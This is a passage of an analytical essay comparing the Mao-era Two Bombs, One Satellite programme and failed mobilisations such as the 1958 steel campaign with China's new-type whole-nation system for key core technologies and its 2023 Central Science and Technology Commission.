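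The link to socialism is much weaker. Li and Yu (2023), a public administration researcher and an undergraduate at Fudan University, list the American Manhattan Project and Apollo programme beside Two Bombs, One Satellite as typical old-style whole-nation projects. Huang and Cheng (2015), in *“科技举国体制”的再审视*, complain that people notice the system's strengths but pay little attention to its limits or the special circumstances that produced it. Those circumstances included American nuclear threats, a Soviet model to copy and a worldwide turn towards very large research projects.

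### The bargain behind the twelve-year plan

Standard Chinese accounts also credit a united and far-sighted leadership, most often citing the twelve-year science plan of 1956 as evidence. But Wang Zuoyue (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, found that the plan came out of political bargaining among the leaders and between them and the scientists.

V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist and chief adviser to the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave an important early push to national research planning when he proposed it in January 1955. Neither his proposal nor the academy's report endorsing it mentioned defence. The Politburo discussed both in April, while Mao and Zhou Enlai were out of town. By then the leadership had decided to build the bomb, and Wang Zuoyue sees that decision as the main reason it took up Kovda's idea.

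The bargaining was largely about whether the Party could trust its scientists, since most of the senior ones had trained in the West. During the Thought Remolding campaign of 1951 and 1952, junior colleagues and former students denounced professors at public sessions. A senior chemist at the academy's Shanghai branch killed himself, as did his wife and two workers. The physicist Wu Youxun, a vice-president of the academy, bought a rope to kill himself before his wife and friends talked him out of it.

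Zhou tried to repair the damage at a Party conference in January 1956. He said that the vast majority of intellectuals already belonged to the working class, and warned that China would make big mistakes if it kept neglecting long-term research. Mao would not go as far as Zhou on the scientists' loyalty, but he rebuked officials who thought they could manage without them, saying of modern aircraft that "we crude types won't do".

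The plan gave the scientists a better political standing and Zhou an orderly list of projects to take to Moscow. Mao hoped it would bring faster growth. He also saw planning as a means of control, and told scientists in 1957 that the Party could lead science through it. Their agreement lasted about a year and a half. In 1957 Mao turned on the intellectuals again, and during the Great Leap Forward he attacked Zhou so harshly for "rightist" caution that Zhou offered to resign.

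None of this refutes the argument that concentrated resources made the programme succeed, but it makes the success harder to explain. The bomb programme survived even though the coalition that wrote the plan fell apart seven years before the first test.

### A commission above the ministries

Lu Feng and He Pengyu, of Peking University's School of Government, attribute the success to a special kind of institution. Their article *National System and Major Breakthroughs* (2021) draws lessons from how China used special institutions to complete major tasks. Its sequel, *The New-Type System of Nationwide Mobilization* (2024), describes the whole-nation system as a "task system" that the political leadership uses to carry through a major change at a critical stage of the country's development. If they are right, a planned economy is not enough by itself. China had one throughout these years, but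 its ministries still could not make each other cooperate. The Central Special Commission, set up in 1962, had the power to make them do so.

*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) builds on the 2021 article and explains where the commission's power came from. Zhou chaired it as a Party body while running the government as premier, so he could give orders in both hierarchies. Its military members extended its reach into the army. Scientists also had working contact with the leaders, so they could report bad news as well as receive orders. This allowed Zhou to "institutionalize personalistic policymaking", in the paper's phrase. The commission worked because Zhou led it and Mao backed him, and an identical body under a weaker chairman might have achieved very little.

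The Central Special Commission could also settle priorities. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) records that in November 1961 the defence science commission proposed a seven-year plan that put missiles first. A year later the Central Special Commission put the atomic bomb ahead of every other advanced weapon, a decision no single ministry could have made for the others.

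The timing is a problem for this explanation. When the commission first met, in November 1962, the programme was nearly eight years old and the theorists were close to understanding how the bomb would work. The 1964 target also predated the commission. Jiao and Sun note that in May 1961 the Second Ministry, which ran the nuclear industry, had raised the idea of a test in 1964. After touring the sites that autumn, the general Zhang Aiping reported that 1964 was possible if the programme's basic needs were met.

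China tested the bomb in October 1964, so the commission kept the programme to a schedule that others had drawn up. Meeting that schedule was still a considerable achievement, because Zhang's estimate depended on supplies and cooperation that the Second Ministry could not obtain alone, and very large engineering projects usually finish late.

### Soviet help

Soviet leaders and scientists used to claim that their help had saved China at least fifteen years. Shen and Xia more cautiously credit the Soviet Union with helping to establish a complete nuclear industry. They judge that the end of Soviet aid slowed China but came far too late to stop it. The cutoff may even have strengthened Mao's determination.

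Chinese accounts tend to play down Soviet help. Jiao and Sun, who work at the Academy's institute for the history of science, write that China received no core technology from abroad. Yet in the same article they quote Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the missile work, recalling that the Soviet Union had supplied many key technologies for making nuclear weapons within a fairly short time. They also link Soviet help to the uranium mines, the fuel plant and the nuclear test site. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Nie's recollection, and he was in a better position to know.

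*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* makes the fullest case that China did not depend on Soviet aid. It relies on Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology, who compared what the Soviets promised with what they delivered. Soviet engineers supervised the building of China's first research reactor, for example, but never handed over the initial designs. Liu and Liu conclude that even after the Soviets pulled out, China was on course for a test in 1964 or 1965. This proves less than the article suggests, because China may have been on course as a result of several years spent absorbing Soviet training and equipment.

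Soviet help best explains the early years, when it gave China a missile to copy and much of an enrichment plant. Soviet help does not explain how Chinese teams made the plant's missing membranes, designed an implosion bomb or later built a hydrogen bomb.

Both sides also tend to leave out a drawback of Soviet aid. Wang Zuoyue argues that in the early 1950s it gave Beijing little reason to organise its own scientists. A popular saying in the Party was that China should rely on workers for production and on Soviet experts for technology.

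### Scientists trained abroad

Almost all the scientists the government honoured in 1999 had studied or worked abroad. The engineer Qian Xuesen is the best example of what they contributed, because he did several jobs when very few people in China could have done even one of them. *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons* (Jiang Yuping, 2025) credits him with directing the missile plan, setting up the design organisation, teaching its staff to design missiles and introducing a method for managing the whole project. He was also the technical head of the 1966 test that put a live warhead on a missile.

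But the list of medal recipients is poor evidence about the whole programme, because it includes leaders and leaves out the thousands of Chinese-trained graduates who worked for them.

A better reason to doubt that talent alone was enough is that many of these scientists were already in China in the early 1950s, and the state made little use of them. The chemist Fu Ying came back from the United States in 1950 and could do no research until 1954. In those years the government mostly wanted the Academy to solve routine production problems. The scientists were probably indispensable, but they achieved little of this kind until the leadership gave them a task and the means to carry it out.

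### Shelter from Mao's campaigns

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that nuclear programmes succeed when leaders respect the "professional autonomy" of their experts, and that rulers who treat the state as personal property tend to wreck their own projects by interfering. By this argument, China's programme under Mao should have failed.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* applies this argument to China and gives much of the credit to Nie. He left daily research decisions to the specialists and then wrote the practice into rules called the Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work. Above him, Zhou and Liu Shaoqi, another senior Party leader, restrained Mao's hostility to experts.

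Scientists outside the programme had good reason to want such protection. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, the Party labelled 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates rightists and sent them to the countryside. The article also compares the bomb with the navy's submarine-launched missile, which had less protection and suffered more from the Cultural Revolution. But that missile and its submarine also had a lower priority than the bomb, so politics alone can't explain their troubles.

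Much of the evidence that the programme was sheltered from Mao's campaigns comes from after 1966, too late to explain the bomb of 1964. The protection was also incomplete. People in the programme went hungry during the famine, and a mob later killed its leading missile materials expert. Shelter helps to explain why the campaigns did not destroy the programme, but not how it solved technical problems such as enriching uranium.

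### Cheung's model, and the small number of weapons

Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defence industry at the University of California, San Diego, combines several of these explanations in a four-part model of the Mao-era system.

One explanation has four parts. The first is selectivity. China was poor, so it gave major funding only to a few projects vital to national security. The second is authoritarian control, which meant that top Party leaders ran those projects directly, through bodies such as the Central Special Commission. The third is mobilisation. Leaders could draw people, materials and whole institutions from the rest of the country, although they had to work against a fragmented bureaucracy. The fourth is a mixture of imitation and innovation. Most Chinese research copied foreign technology, but the strategic weapons programmes mainly had to invent their own because foreigners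 would not share theirs.

Naughton and colleagues, including Cheung, had earlier described China's mobilisations as heavily reliant on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign technology. Both descriptions fit part of the record. Chinese engineers started by copying a Soviet missile and were designing their own within a few years. Naughton and colleagues' description also covers later weapons programmes.

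Cheung adds that China was on a war footing, which made mobilisation easy to justify. This explanation fits the early 1960s better than the start of the programme. Wang Zuoyue points out that Mao told foreign journalists in January 1956 that peace might last ten years. Mao wanted the bomb for prestige as well as safety, and said that China needed it to keep others from bullying it.

Cheung observes that the original work took place in laboratories and design institutes and does not seem to have carried over into production, since China's output of strategic weapons stayed low throughout the Mao period. By Western estimates, China had fewer than 100 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the United States had about 26,000. Even a few dozen warheads could deter an attack, so the low output did not make the programme a failure. But it does make the programme a poor precedent for manufacturing a difficult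 technology in quantity, though it remains a precedent for developing one.

The model describes the programme better than it explains its success. Cheung does not rank the four parts, and a list drawn from a success can't show which of them mattered. Comparing the programme with mobilisations that failed would help show which parts did.

### The mobilisations that failed

In August 1958 the leadership called for China to double its steel output that year to 10.7 million tonnes. Party secretaries took personal charge of the campaign. At its height some 90 million people were building and feeding small furnaces, many of them in villages. They melted down cooking pots and tools and cut down forests for fuel, while crops rotted in the fields. The government announced that it had beaten the target with 11 million tonnes, but about 3 million tonnes of that was useless.

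The campaign had more people than any weapons project ever had, as well as Mao's full support, and it used a technology that other countries had mastered long before. It still failed, so resources, political backing and authoritarian control were clearly not enough.

One difference was that local officials could exaggerate steel tonnage, and their careers depended on reporting more of it, whereas nobody could fake a nuclear explosion. In addition, most of the steelworkers were farmers who knew nothing about steel, and the metal had to be good and cheap enough for ordinary use.

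The satellite project of the same year is a closer comparison. After Mao called for a satellite in May 1958, the Chinese Academy of Sciences formed a special group and aimed to launch one before October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. The project had a clear goal, Mao's support and some of the country's best scientists, and the Soviet Union had already shown that a satellite was possible. But China had no rocket that could reach orbit and very few people who knew how to build one. In January 1959 Zhang Jingfu, who ran the work at the Academy, postponed the satellite so that his staff could learn on simpler research rockets. Jiao and Sun, who are generally admiring, concede that the effort made little real progress.

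China's second attempt at a satellite succeeded. At the end of 1964 the physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Zhou Enlai that satellites would be useful for defence, and that work on them would help the long-range missile and advanced industry. The following year the Central Special Commission decided to develop a launch rocket, with its first two stages based on a long-range missile and a new third stage. The rocket put a satellite into orbit in April 1970.

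Between the attempts, the project had gained a commission above the ministries, which supports Lu and He's argument, and the missile programme had given it the basis of a rocket. The rocket probably mattered more, because even with such a commission the project could not have put a satellite into orbit in 1959.

The best evidence for selectivity comes from nuclear research. The branch institutes that the Academy opened across the country in 1958 worked in the same field as the bomb programme and had the same leaders, but they spread the effort thinly. Within four years the government had merged most of them, while the core programme went on to build the bomb.

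### What the template needs

*Organization Modes of China's Scientific and Technological Research Projects* (Liu Jiejiao, Liu Bingbing and Wang Xuye, 2024) argues that the complexity of a technology and the kind of demand for it help determine which way of organising research will work. The cases from the 1950s and 1960s support this. The method that produced the bomb depended on six conditions, some of which had more to do with the bomb than with the Chinese state. The failures lacked several of these conditions, but so few cases, all from one country, can't prove that every condition is essential.

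| Condition | Atomic bomb, 1964 | First satellite project, 1958 | Steel campaign, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass-or-fail goal | Yes | Yes | No, officials could inflate tonnage |
| Proof that others had reached it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One command above the ministries | Yes, from 1962 | No, the Academy ran it | Only in part, since local Party secretaries ran the furnaces |
| Inputs the state owned | Yes | No suitable rocket existed | Yes, or it could take them |
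| Specialists the state could assign | Yes | Too few who knew rockets | No, mostly farmers |
| A product needed in small numbers at any price | Yes | Yes | No |

A pass-or-fail goal allowed people who did not understand the science to supervise the scientists. Zhou and his colleagues knew little atomic physics, but they could tell whether a bomb had exploded. Li and Yu write that the defining features of the old projects included a single clear goal and a named person or organisation responsible for reaching it.

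Other countries had already shown that such weapons could be built, which removed the programme's greatest risk. Three countries had tested atomic bombs before China decided to build one, and Jiao and Sun stress that the scientific principles were no longer secret. Liu Yudong (2019), in *“两弹一星”工程中的后发优势与劣势分析及启示*, counts avoiding risk and following others among the main advantages of starting late. Proof from abroad is the least tested of the six conditions, because China's steel and satellite campaigns failed even though other countries already had both.

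The programme's leaders had to have enough authority to overrule ministers and be close enough to the work to know what was delaying it. China's top leaders also ordered the steel campaign, but thousands of local officials carried it out in competition with each other. The Central Special Commission, by contrast, dealt directly with particular mines and factories.

State ownership of almost all industry came only after the decision to build the bomb. In October 1955, nine months after that decision, Mao was still persuading private businessmen that nationalising their factories would be good for the country. By the end of 1956, almost no private industry remained. So when the Central Committee gave the nuclear ministry other ministries' factories in 1961, it was moving property within the state and did not have to pay owners or negotiate contracts.

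The leadership could move people in much the same way. It picked a chief scientist and then supplied the staff and equipment, a method that Jia Baoyu, Ying Yan and Liu Li (2022) call "choosing the general and assigning the troops" in *“点将配兵”与重大突破*. They recommend using it again for major strategic projects, alongside newer and more competitive methods. The method was easier to use in the 1960s because a Chinese physicist had only one possible employer and could not easily leave the country.

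Finally, the state needed only a few bombs and was ready to pay almost anything for them. Li and Yu describe the old projects as free of economic cost limits. Enrichment plants did not have to make a profit, and warheads did not have to be cheaper than foreign ones. Before the first test, some people objected to the cost, including the novelist Louis Cha, who argued in his Hong Kong newspaper, *Ming Pao*, that China should put its economy first. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, publicly repeated his view that the bomb mattered more than trousers. Hong Kong was then a British colony, and Cha's objections had no effect on the programme.

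## What the new-type whole-nation system means

Private companies now own much of China's industry, and physicists can choose between employers, so two of the conditions under which China built the bomb no longer hold across its economy. The new-type whole-nation system is the leadership's attempt to keep concentrating resources as it did in the 1960s while working with companies and people it does not directly command.

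### The official definition

On 6 September 2022 Xi chaired a meeting of the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reforms, the Party body that approves major reforms. The commission adopted a document on the system, along with others on subjects such as rural land and village health care. The title of the document on the system begins with "Opinions", which in Chinese government usage means guidance that officials have to follow.

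Cheung quotes this document's definition of the system as "an organizational model and operating mechanism" that serves the country's major needs and targets key core technologies and bottlenecks. The system should use the "decisive role of the market in resource allocation", make better use of government, ensure that people carry out their responsibilities and draw on China's vast domestic demand. It should also combine the country's "strategic science and technology forces" with "social resources" to solve major technical problems.

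The first words describe the system as a method, which officials can apply to some technologies and not others. It applies to key core technologies, which give a strategic advantage to any country that controls them. Party leaders mostly use the phrase for things that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*. A bottleneck, or chokepoint technology, is one that foreign suppliers control and could refuse to sell.

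*Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) points out that China has no authoritative public list of these technologies. The closest substitute is a set of newspaper articles from 2018 about 35 technologies that other countries controlled, including operating systems and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. The September meeting also aimed to do more than replace imports. According to Xinhua's report, its targets included technologies in which China could have a first-mover advantage and frontier technologies "that will lead future development".

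The market's "decisive role" is the hardest clause to interpret. The Party adopted the phrase for the whole economy in November 2013, meaning that prices and competition, rather than officials, should determine where most money, labour and materials go. For the new-type system, a narrower reading makes more sense, in which the state chooses the problem and competition helps to decide who works on it, with whose money and at what price. The literal reading would leave a national system little to do, because key core technologies are largely the ones that the market has failed to produce in China.

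In Xinhua's report, Xi refers only to "market mechanisms", in a sentence that also mentions stronger Party and state leadership of major research. The meeting also called for an "authoritative" system of decision and command. Chinese law, however, uses stronger language about the market. The Science and Technology Progress Law was revised in December 2021, nine months before the commission adopted its definition, and Article 4 combines the new-type whole-nation system with the market's decisive role in allocating resources for innovation.

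Making better use of government partly means that ministries should spend less time administering research and more time helping others do it. The clause on responsibilities resembles the way the Central Special Commission worked in the 1960s. Domestic demand matters because a new product needs customers before it can become good and cheap.

The law also lists national laboratories, state research institutes, leading research universities and leading technology companies as the strategic forces. "Social resources" is a looser category. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* takes it to cover private firms, local governments, policy banks and venture capital. A private company can fall into either group, and the same explainer counts Huawei among the strategic forces.

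### Where the term comes from

The term was in use by October 2015, when the Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, one of its full meetings, discussed the next five-year plan. According to a 2025 commentary by the Party journal Qiushi, Xi's explanation of the proposal called for using the advantages of the "new-type whole-nation system" under a market economy. Li and Yu attribute the same words to the plenum itself. Other sources give later dates. The economist Ye Hang, in *新型举国体制彰显中国制度和文化优势*, dates the term to the September 2022 meeting, and the Jamestown Foundation dates its "modern framing" to around 2019.

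Researchers were using the term before the Party leadership did. The science ministry's office for major projects held a seminar on the new-type whole-nation system in Shanghai on 1 June 2011, according to the Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST). Li and Yu cite a 2014 article by Li Zhe and Su Nan with the term in its title.

Zhong Shuhua, a professor of public administration at HUST, spoke at the seminar. He had proposed a "whole-nation system for science and technology" in September 2008, while defending a research project at the ministry, and published a long paper on it in 2009. Some colleagues feared the idea would take Chinese science back to central planning. To reassure them, he worked out in more detail how the system would operate and how it would relate to a market economy.

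As Zhong's own university, HUST naturally gives him a good deal of credit, but its account does not show that he coined the "new-type" version. HUST also says that the government's reform programme of June 2010 "re-emphasised" a whole-nation system for innovation, so officials had probably used similar words before. The full term was in use by 2014 at the latest, and by 2011 if HUST has the seminar's name right. The Party leadership adopted it in 2015 and defined it in 2022.

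### How a phrase became a doctrine

The term did not become prominent until 2019, but China already knew how much it depended on foreign technology. In 2016 advisers on its manufacturing strategy counted 287 core components, 268 key materials and 46 basic industrial technologies that it had to get from abroad. Ding Ke's *米中ハイテク摩擦と中国における産業政策の変容*, a Japanese study of industrial policy, cites these figures and describes how much China had gained from open exchange. Between 2000 and 2010, joint research with foreigners raised the quality of Chinese companies' patents by 138 percent, compared with less than 40 percent for companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany.

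American export controls made this dependence dangerous. In April 2018 the United States barred the telecommunications company ZTE from buying American parts, which halted much of its business until Washington lifted the ban that summer. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei. Under China's earlier policy of "indigenous innovation", Chinese firms were supposed to master core technologies while remaining part of the global economy. Ding sees the conflict as moving China from that policy to the new-type whole-nation system.

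The American controls explain the doctrine's rise better than its origin. Xi used the term in 2015, and Groenewegen-Lau notes that Xi was already calling for self-reliance in core digital technologies in 2016, before the main restrictions.

On 20 February 2019 Xi met the team behind Chang'e-4, which had made the first landing on the far side of the Moon the month before. He called the mission "another vivid practice" in exploring how to build a new-type whole-nation system, and praised its independent, collaborative and open innovation. Because Chang'e-4 was a space mission, the link with Two Bombs, One Satellite was easy to see. The word "exploring" suggests that Xi did not yet regard the system as finished.

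That October the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum called for building the system "for key core technologies under a socialist market economy". The 2015 text had listed more general aims, reaching strategic heights and protecting national security, whereas the plenum directed the system specifically at technologies that foreigners could withhold.

Cheung writes that the Covid pandemic then paused the rollout until September 2022. The pause was only partial, because the 2021 five-year plan gave the system an important role in what it called the battle for key core technologies, and the revised law followed that December.

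By the time of the September meeting, the United States had moved to ban exports of some advanced chips to China. Kevin Yao of Reuters reported the meeting against that background and traced the system back to the nuclear programme of the 1960s. On 7 October Washington announced much broader controls on chips and the machines that make them. Nine days later the Party opened its twentieth congress, where Xi called in his report for improving both the leadership's unified control over science and the new-type whole-nation system. The words "market economy", which had accompanied the term in 2015, 2019 and September 2022, are missing from that sentence. The omission may be mere abbreviation, but Xi was now explicit about the Party's control over science.

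### What is new about it

The new doctrine lets organisations compete for a task. Cheung cites Hu Yongshun, who argued in the state magazine *Liaowang* in January 2020 that older projects, such as nuclear weapons, belonged to one industry and usually went to one research organisation, whereas AI and quantum technology need large teams from many fields. Chang'e-4 therefore accepted research bids from outside the space industry, partly to reduce engineering costs.

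Hu's historical account is wrong about the atomic bomb, which drew on hundreds of factories and institutes in many industries. Those factories worked under orders, while an institute could choose whether to bid for work on Chang'e-4. The state has since extended the idea through open-bid appointment (*jiebang guashuai*), in which it publishes a technical problem and the winning team leads the work. The first research programmes under the 2021 five-year plan included 87 such tasks, according to the *People's Daily* (2022).

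Funding can now also come from the market, which Cheung says is meant to reduce reliance on the state. The law supports stock market listings for technology companies and encourages banks to lend against patents. It also encourages innovation consortia, in which firms, universities and institutes work together on a research task. These consortia are encouraged to organise themselves "by market mechanisms" and share the results and risks, a stake that factories did not have when they gave up engineers to the nuclear ministry in 1961.

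Unlike the weapons programme, the new system also needs ordinary buyers, and the law uses government purchasing to provide the first ones. Under Article 91, government bodies must buy a Chinese innovation that meets their requirements. If it is new to the market, they must be among the first to buy it and cannot reject it for lacking a sales record. If the product does not exist yet, they can order it, preferably choosing the developer by competition, and buy it once it passes its tests.

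Li and Yu explain that users matter so much because, for forty years, many of China's high-tech industries worked inside the supply chains of multinational companies. They had little contact with Chinese equipment makers or laboratories, so no domestic chain was ready to take over when foreign supplies stopped. A state project that invents a component without finding anyone to use it would not solve that problem.

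The last addition is openness to foreign cooperation, though it is the least new of these features because the weapons programme began with Soviet help. Article 83 encourages foreign-owned companies in China and foreign scientists to take on state research projects. But the law restricts taking key core technologies out of the country, and Zhang Fen and Bai Qiang (2025), in *新型举国体制的新特征、运行逻辑与关键落实机制*, want China to control how much it shares at key stages of joint work. Groenewegen-Lau finds that Beijing's long-term plans leave foreign technology firms only a limited role.

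Zhang and Bai attribute this to a change of purpose. The old system had to develop weapons that China lacked, while the new one must also produce competitive technologies, for the economy as well as for defence. That standard is much harder to meet because foreign competitors keep raising it.

### How it differs from central planning and ordinary subsidy

Under the new-type system, the state intervenes in selected technologies, while companies set prices and output for most goods. The Jamestown Foundation therefore rejects the idea that the doctrine is renamed central planning. The 1958 steel campaign, which had a national tonnage target, is an extreme example of central planning.

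An ordinary subsidy can be confused with the new system because both can put public money into private research. But companies that claim China's tax deduction for research spending choose their own research. In 2021 the government raised the extra deduction for manufacturers to 100 percent, which let them deduct twice what they had spent. A maker of washing machines could claim it on much the same terms as a maker of chip equipment. Companies saved 330 billion yuan through the deduction in the first three quarters of that year, the *People's Daily* reported, nearly as much as in the whole of 2019.

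In the 87 open-bid tasks, by contrast, the state named the problem and then looked for someone to solve it. The two kinds of support overlap. For example, the law gives tax relief on equipment that China cannot make and that a major national research project has to import. But a tax break is not a whole-nation effort unless it comes with a particular goal and someone responsible for reaching it.

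### What Chinese scholars disagree about

Chinese scholars in this debate rarely question whether the state should lead on some technologies, but they disagree about how long it should lead and how much of the work the market should organise.

Lu and He see the whole-nation system as a "task system". In 2021 they wrote that completing major tasks is the goal and the system is only a means. This implies that a particular mobilisation should end once its task is done, though the leadership might then start another. In 2024 they added that the system's actual form was still changing, and urged their colleagues to move beyond interpreting policy. Their criticism is fair, because many articles on the subject open with a quotation from the latest Party document.

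Li and Yu see the system as long-term, though it is commonly assumed to be a temporary policy for catching up that the state can drop once a bottleneck is gone. Their evidence is the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the American government set up in 1988 to help small manufacturers cope with Japanese and German competition. The emergency passed, but the programme grew into a permanent network of 51 centres and nearly 450 service points. The Obama administration built on it when starting a network of manufacturing research institutes in 2012. Li and Yu argue that public bodies need this continuity to build up knowledge for the next problem.

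Li and Yu's argument is sensible, but the partnership is a weak example for key core technologies because, as they acknowledge, it never aimed at technical breakthroughs. Another of their three cases, a national semiconductor centre with a planned budget of $11 billion, did not yet fully exist when they wrote.

Other writers also treat the system as permanent. Wang Lisheng and Li Jing (2024), in *以进一步全面深化改革健全新型举国体制的路径探析*, place it in what Marxists call the superstructure, the political and legal institutions that rest on the economy. *科技创新新型举国体制* (2021) calls for a "long-term mechanism" for work on key core technologies, with more use of market competition. Zhang and Bai want a "standing army" of research organisations. Zhu Chunkui (2023), in *科技创新新型举国体制的多重制度逻辑与发展路径*, would have the system also serve open-ended goals such as social inclusion, the environment and peaceful development.

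Some scholars worry more about bureaucracy than about how long the system should last. Li Zhe and Su Nan argued in 2014 that the system should move from administrative to market allocation of resources, and consider a project's returns as well as its goal. Hu Ruyin, a former chief economist of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, takes DARPA, the American defence department's agency for high-risk research, as a model in an essay published in English by CSIS as *The Next Step in Superpower Construction*. DARPA's project managers come from industry, universities and government laboratories, stay for three to five years and do not become civil servants. Hu says this arrangement keeps the agency free of cautious, hierarchical decision-making, and he wants less administrative control over Chinese universities and institutes too.

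Li and Yu cite American agencies to argue that the state should stay involved for decades, while Hu cites them to argue that it should behave less like a bureaucracy. Hu even praises the American system for concentrating "superior forces to take on major undertakings", which is almost exactly what Xi calls the special advantage of socialism.

Zhang and Bai also look to the United States when they propose that companies rather than the state should pay for most basic research, which they say goes against the majority view. They point out that American companies provide about 80 percent of the country's research and development money. But most of that money goes into developing products, and the federal government is still the largest single funder of basic research, so the United States is a poor model for their proposal.

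### Whether command and market can be joined

The official answer is that the state and the market strengthen each other. A July 2024 commentary in Science and Technology Daily claims that the system effectively combines the power to concentrate resources with China's huge market and the market's decisive role. Liu Rui and Dai Wei (2024), in *以新型举国体制实现关键核心技术突破*, give the economic reason for state involvement. Key core technologies are expensive, risky and slow to develop, so the market is unlikely to produce them by itself. Zhang and Bai would have the state lead where the market cannot do the job, and leave companies to compete elsewhere.

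To make the combination work, Li and Yu favour a network in which the members stay separate and an independent body set up by the state holds them to a common goal over many years. They argue that companies that deal with each other only through the market tend to make short-term bargains and keep what they know to themselves, but that a single organisation containing them all would be too big to manage.

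China's Olympic programme is also a whole-nation system, and Groenewegen-Lau compares it with the one for technology. The state supports training and selects athletes through competitions at many levels, but it does not decide who wins at the Games. Exports serve the same purpose in industry as medals do in sport. A company that sells well abroad earns more government support, and its sales give Beijing a measure of success that does not depend on local officials' figures.

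Groenewegen-Lau is nevertheless sceptical of the system as a whole. He sees a "structural tension" in asking for more entrepreneurship while moving control back to the centre. Beijing often gives the job of organising innovation to the most conservative bodies, such as military organisations, old research laboratories, state-owned enterprises and public banks. Large private companies, which did much to make China innovative, hardly appear in its long-term vision.

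He also doubts that the system concentrates resources. Barry Naughton and two co-authors identified about 50 technologies that it seemed to cover, which Groenewegen-Lau considers far too many. Data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear order of priority either, whereas the Central Special Commission had put the atomic bomb first. Groenewegen-Lau could examine only public information, and a secret list may exist. But it would do little to guide private investors, and attracting them is also part of the doctrine.

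Some supporters concede some of the criticisms. Zhang and Bai write that the market has not yet really played its decisive role in China, and that too many departments still issue their own policies. Liu and Dai acknowledge that the old system had drawbacks and risks. They list several tensions the new system must manage, including one between asking researchers for selfless devotion and paying them properly.

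Command and market can work together as long as companies want to reach the goal the state has set. An institute that bid for work on Chang'e-4 presumably wanted the contract. The contradiction appears when their interests diverge. A company that can buy a better foreign chip will usually want to, while the state may want it to use a Chinese one so that the Chinese maker can improve. The 2022 definition has no rule for deciding which should give way. The emphasis on Party command at the meeting that adopted it suggests that the company would have to give way on anything the leadership considers vital.

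## How a national technology task is commanded, staffed and paid for today

In 2022 the Chinese government wanted a secure domestic supply of gallium nitride chips. Gallium nitride handles higher power and frequencies than silicon, so it is useful in mobile phone base stations and weapons. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and SASAC, the owner of the central state-owned enterprises, put the chips on a joint list of 16 products that China should be able to make from start to finish. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence company, led the work through a national research centre that the science ministry had approved.

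Twenty-one organisations took part: four national technology innovation centres, four of CETC's own institutes, two universities and 11 companies, only two of them private. Naughton and colleagues, who reconstructed the case, treat it as typical of the new-type whole-nation system. Two agencies chose the task, a state-owned company ran it, and private companies played a small part.

### Who picks the task

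Since March 2023 the power to choose national tasks has belonged formally to the Central Science and Technology Commission. The reform plan that created this Party body gave it four main duties:

- to strengthen the Party's leadership over science and guide reform of the research system
- to study major strategies, plans and policies
- to decide on national strategic tasks and major research projects, and on the placing of national laboratories
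- to coordinate military and civilian research

Cheung thinks its main job is probably choosing tasks. He is less sure whether it draws up new ones or mostly carries out an existing list of one or two dozen large projects.

The commission replaced four leading groups, including one on science that the premier had chaired. It reports directly to the Politburo and has authority over the science ministry (Qian 2023, *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*). Unlike a leading group, which mostly coordinates other bodies, the commission can issue rules in its own name.

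Beijing kept the name of the commission's head secret for over a year. In July 2023 Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to hold the post. In June 2024 state media revealed that the head was Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took this as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. But Ding had been Xi's chief of staff, so Xi was not giving up much control. Ding also knows more about research than most politicians, having worked for 17 years at a materials institute in Shanghai. He was still the commission's director in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

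The rest of the membership is secret, apart from the minister of natural resources, whose ministry mentioned that he belonged. Cheung infers from his membership that the commission is large, since that ministry is not very important in science. Nobody announced the first meeting. A report by Beijing's city government later revealed that the commission had held three full meetings by the start of 2024. The commission had approved several major projects by that summer, but the authorities had named only one, on minerals and the deep earth.

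The commission's workload is growing. On 29 September 2026 the science minister, Yin Hejun, announced a new batch of major national tasks for the five years to 2030. The Beijing News lists AI, quantum technology, chips, machine tools, food safety and weather forecasting among the subjects.

### Ding's commission and Zhou's

Naughton and colleagues see the new commission as the fourth of its kind, after those the leadership set up in 1962, 1989 and 1999. Each followed a foreign threat or a loss of access to foreign technology. The 1962 commission, which directed the nuclear weapons programme, is the obvious comparison.

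| | Central Special Commission, 1962 | Central Science and Technology Commission, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Zhou Enlai, premier | Ding Xuexiang, executive vice-premier |
| Field | Nuclear weapons, later missiles and satellites | Science and technology as a whole, mainly civilian |
| Main powers | Moving people, materials and money; checking progress; making ministries cooperate | Choosing tasks, placing laboratories, settling plans and policies |
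| Military work | Included | Mostly left to separate military and joint bodies |
| Daily business | A small office | The science ministry |

Both commissions gave a senior leader authority over the ministries, and in its first year the new one met about as often as Zhou's had. But Zhou's commission dealt with particular mines and factories, while the 2023 plan does not mention any power to move engineers or factories between organisations. The Party could still do this with state-owned enterprises, using its power over their managers. The commission would need other means of persuading private companies, whereas Zhou did not have to persuade the factories that made parts for the bomb. In May 2026 Ding visited a memorial to Two Bombs, One Satellite and, according to gov.cn (2026), "encouraged leading tech companies to make original breakthroughs".

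The new commission also oversees far more fields and has to weigh chips against fusion, new medicines and crop breeding. From the public evidence, it looks more like a planning board than the command post of the 1960s, though its unpublished decisions might show otherwise.

### Who turns it into a project

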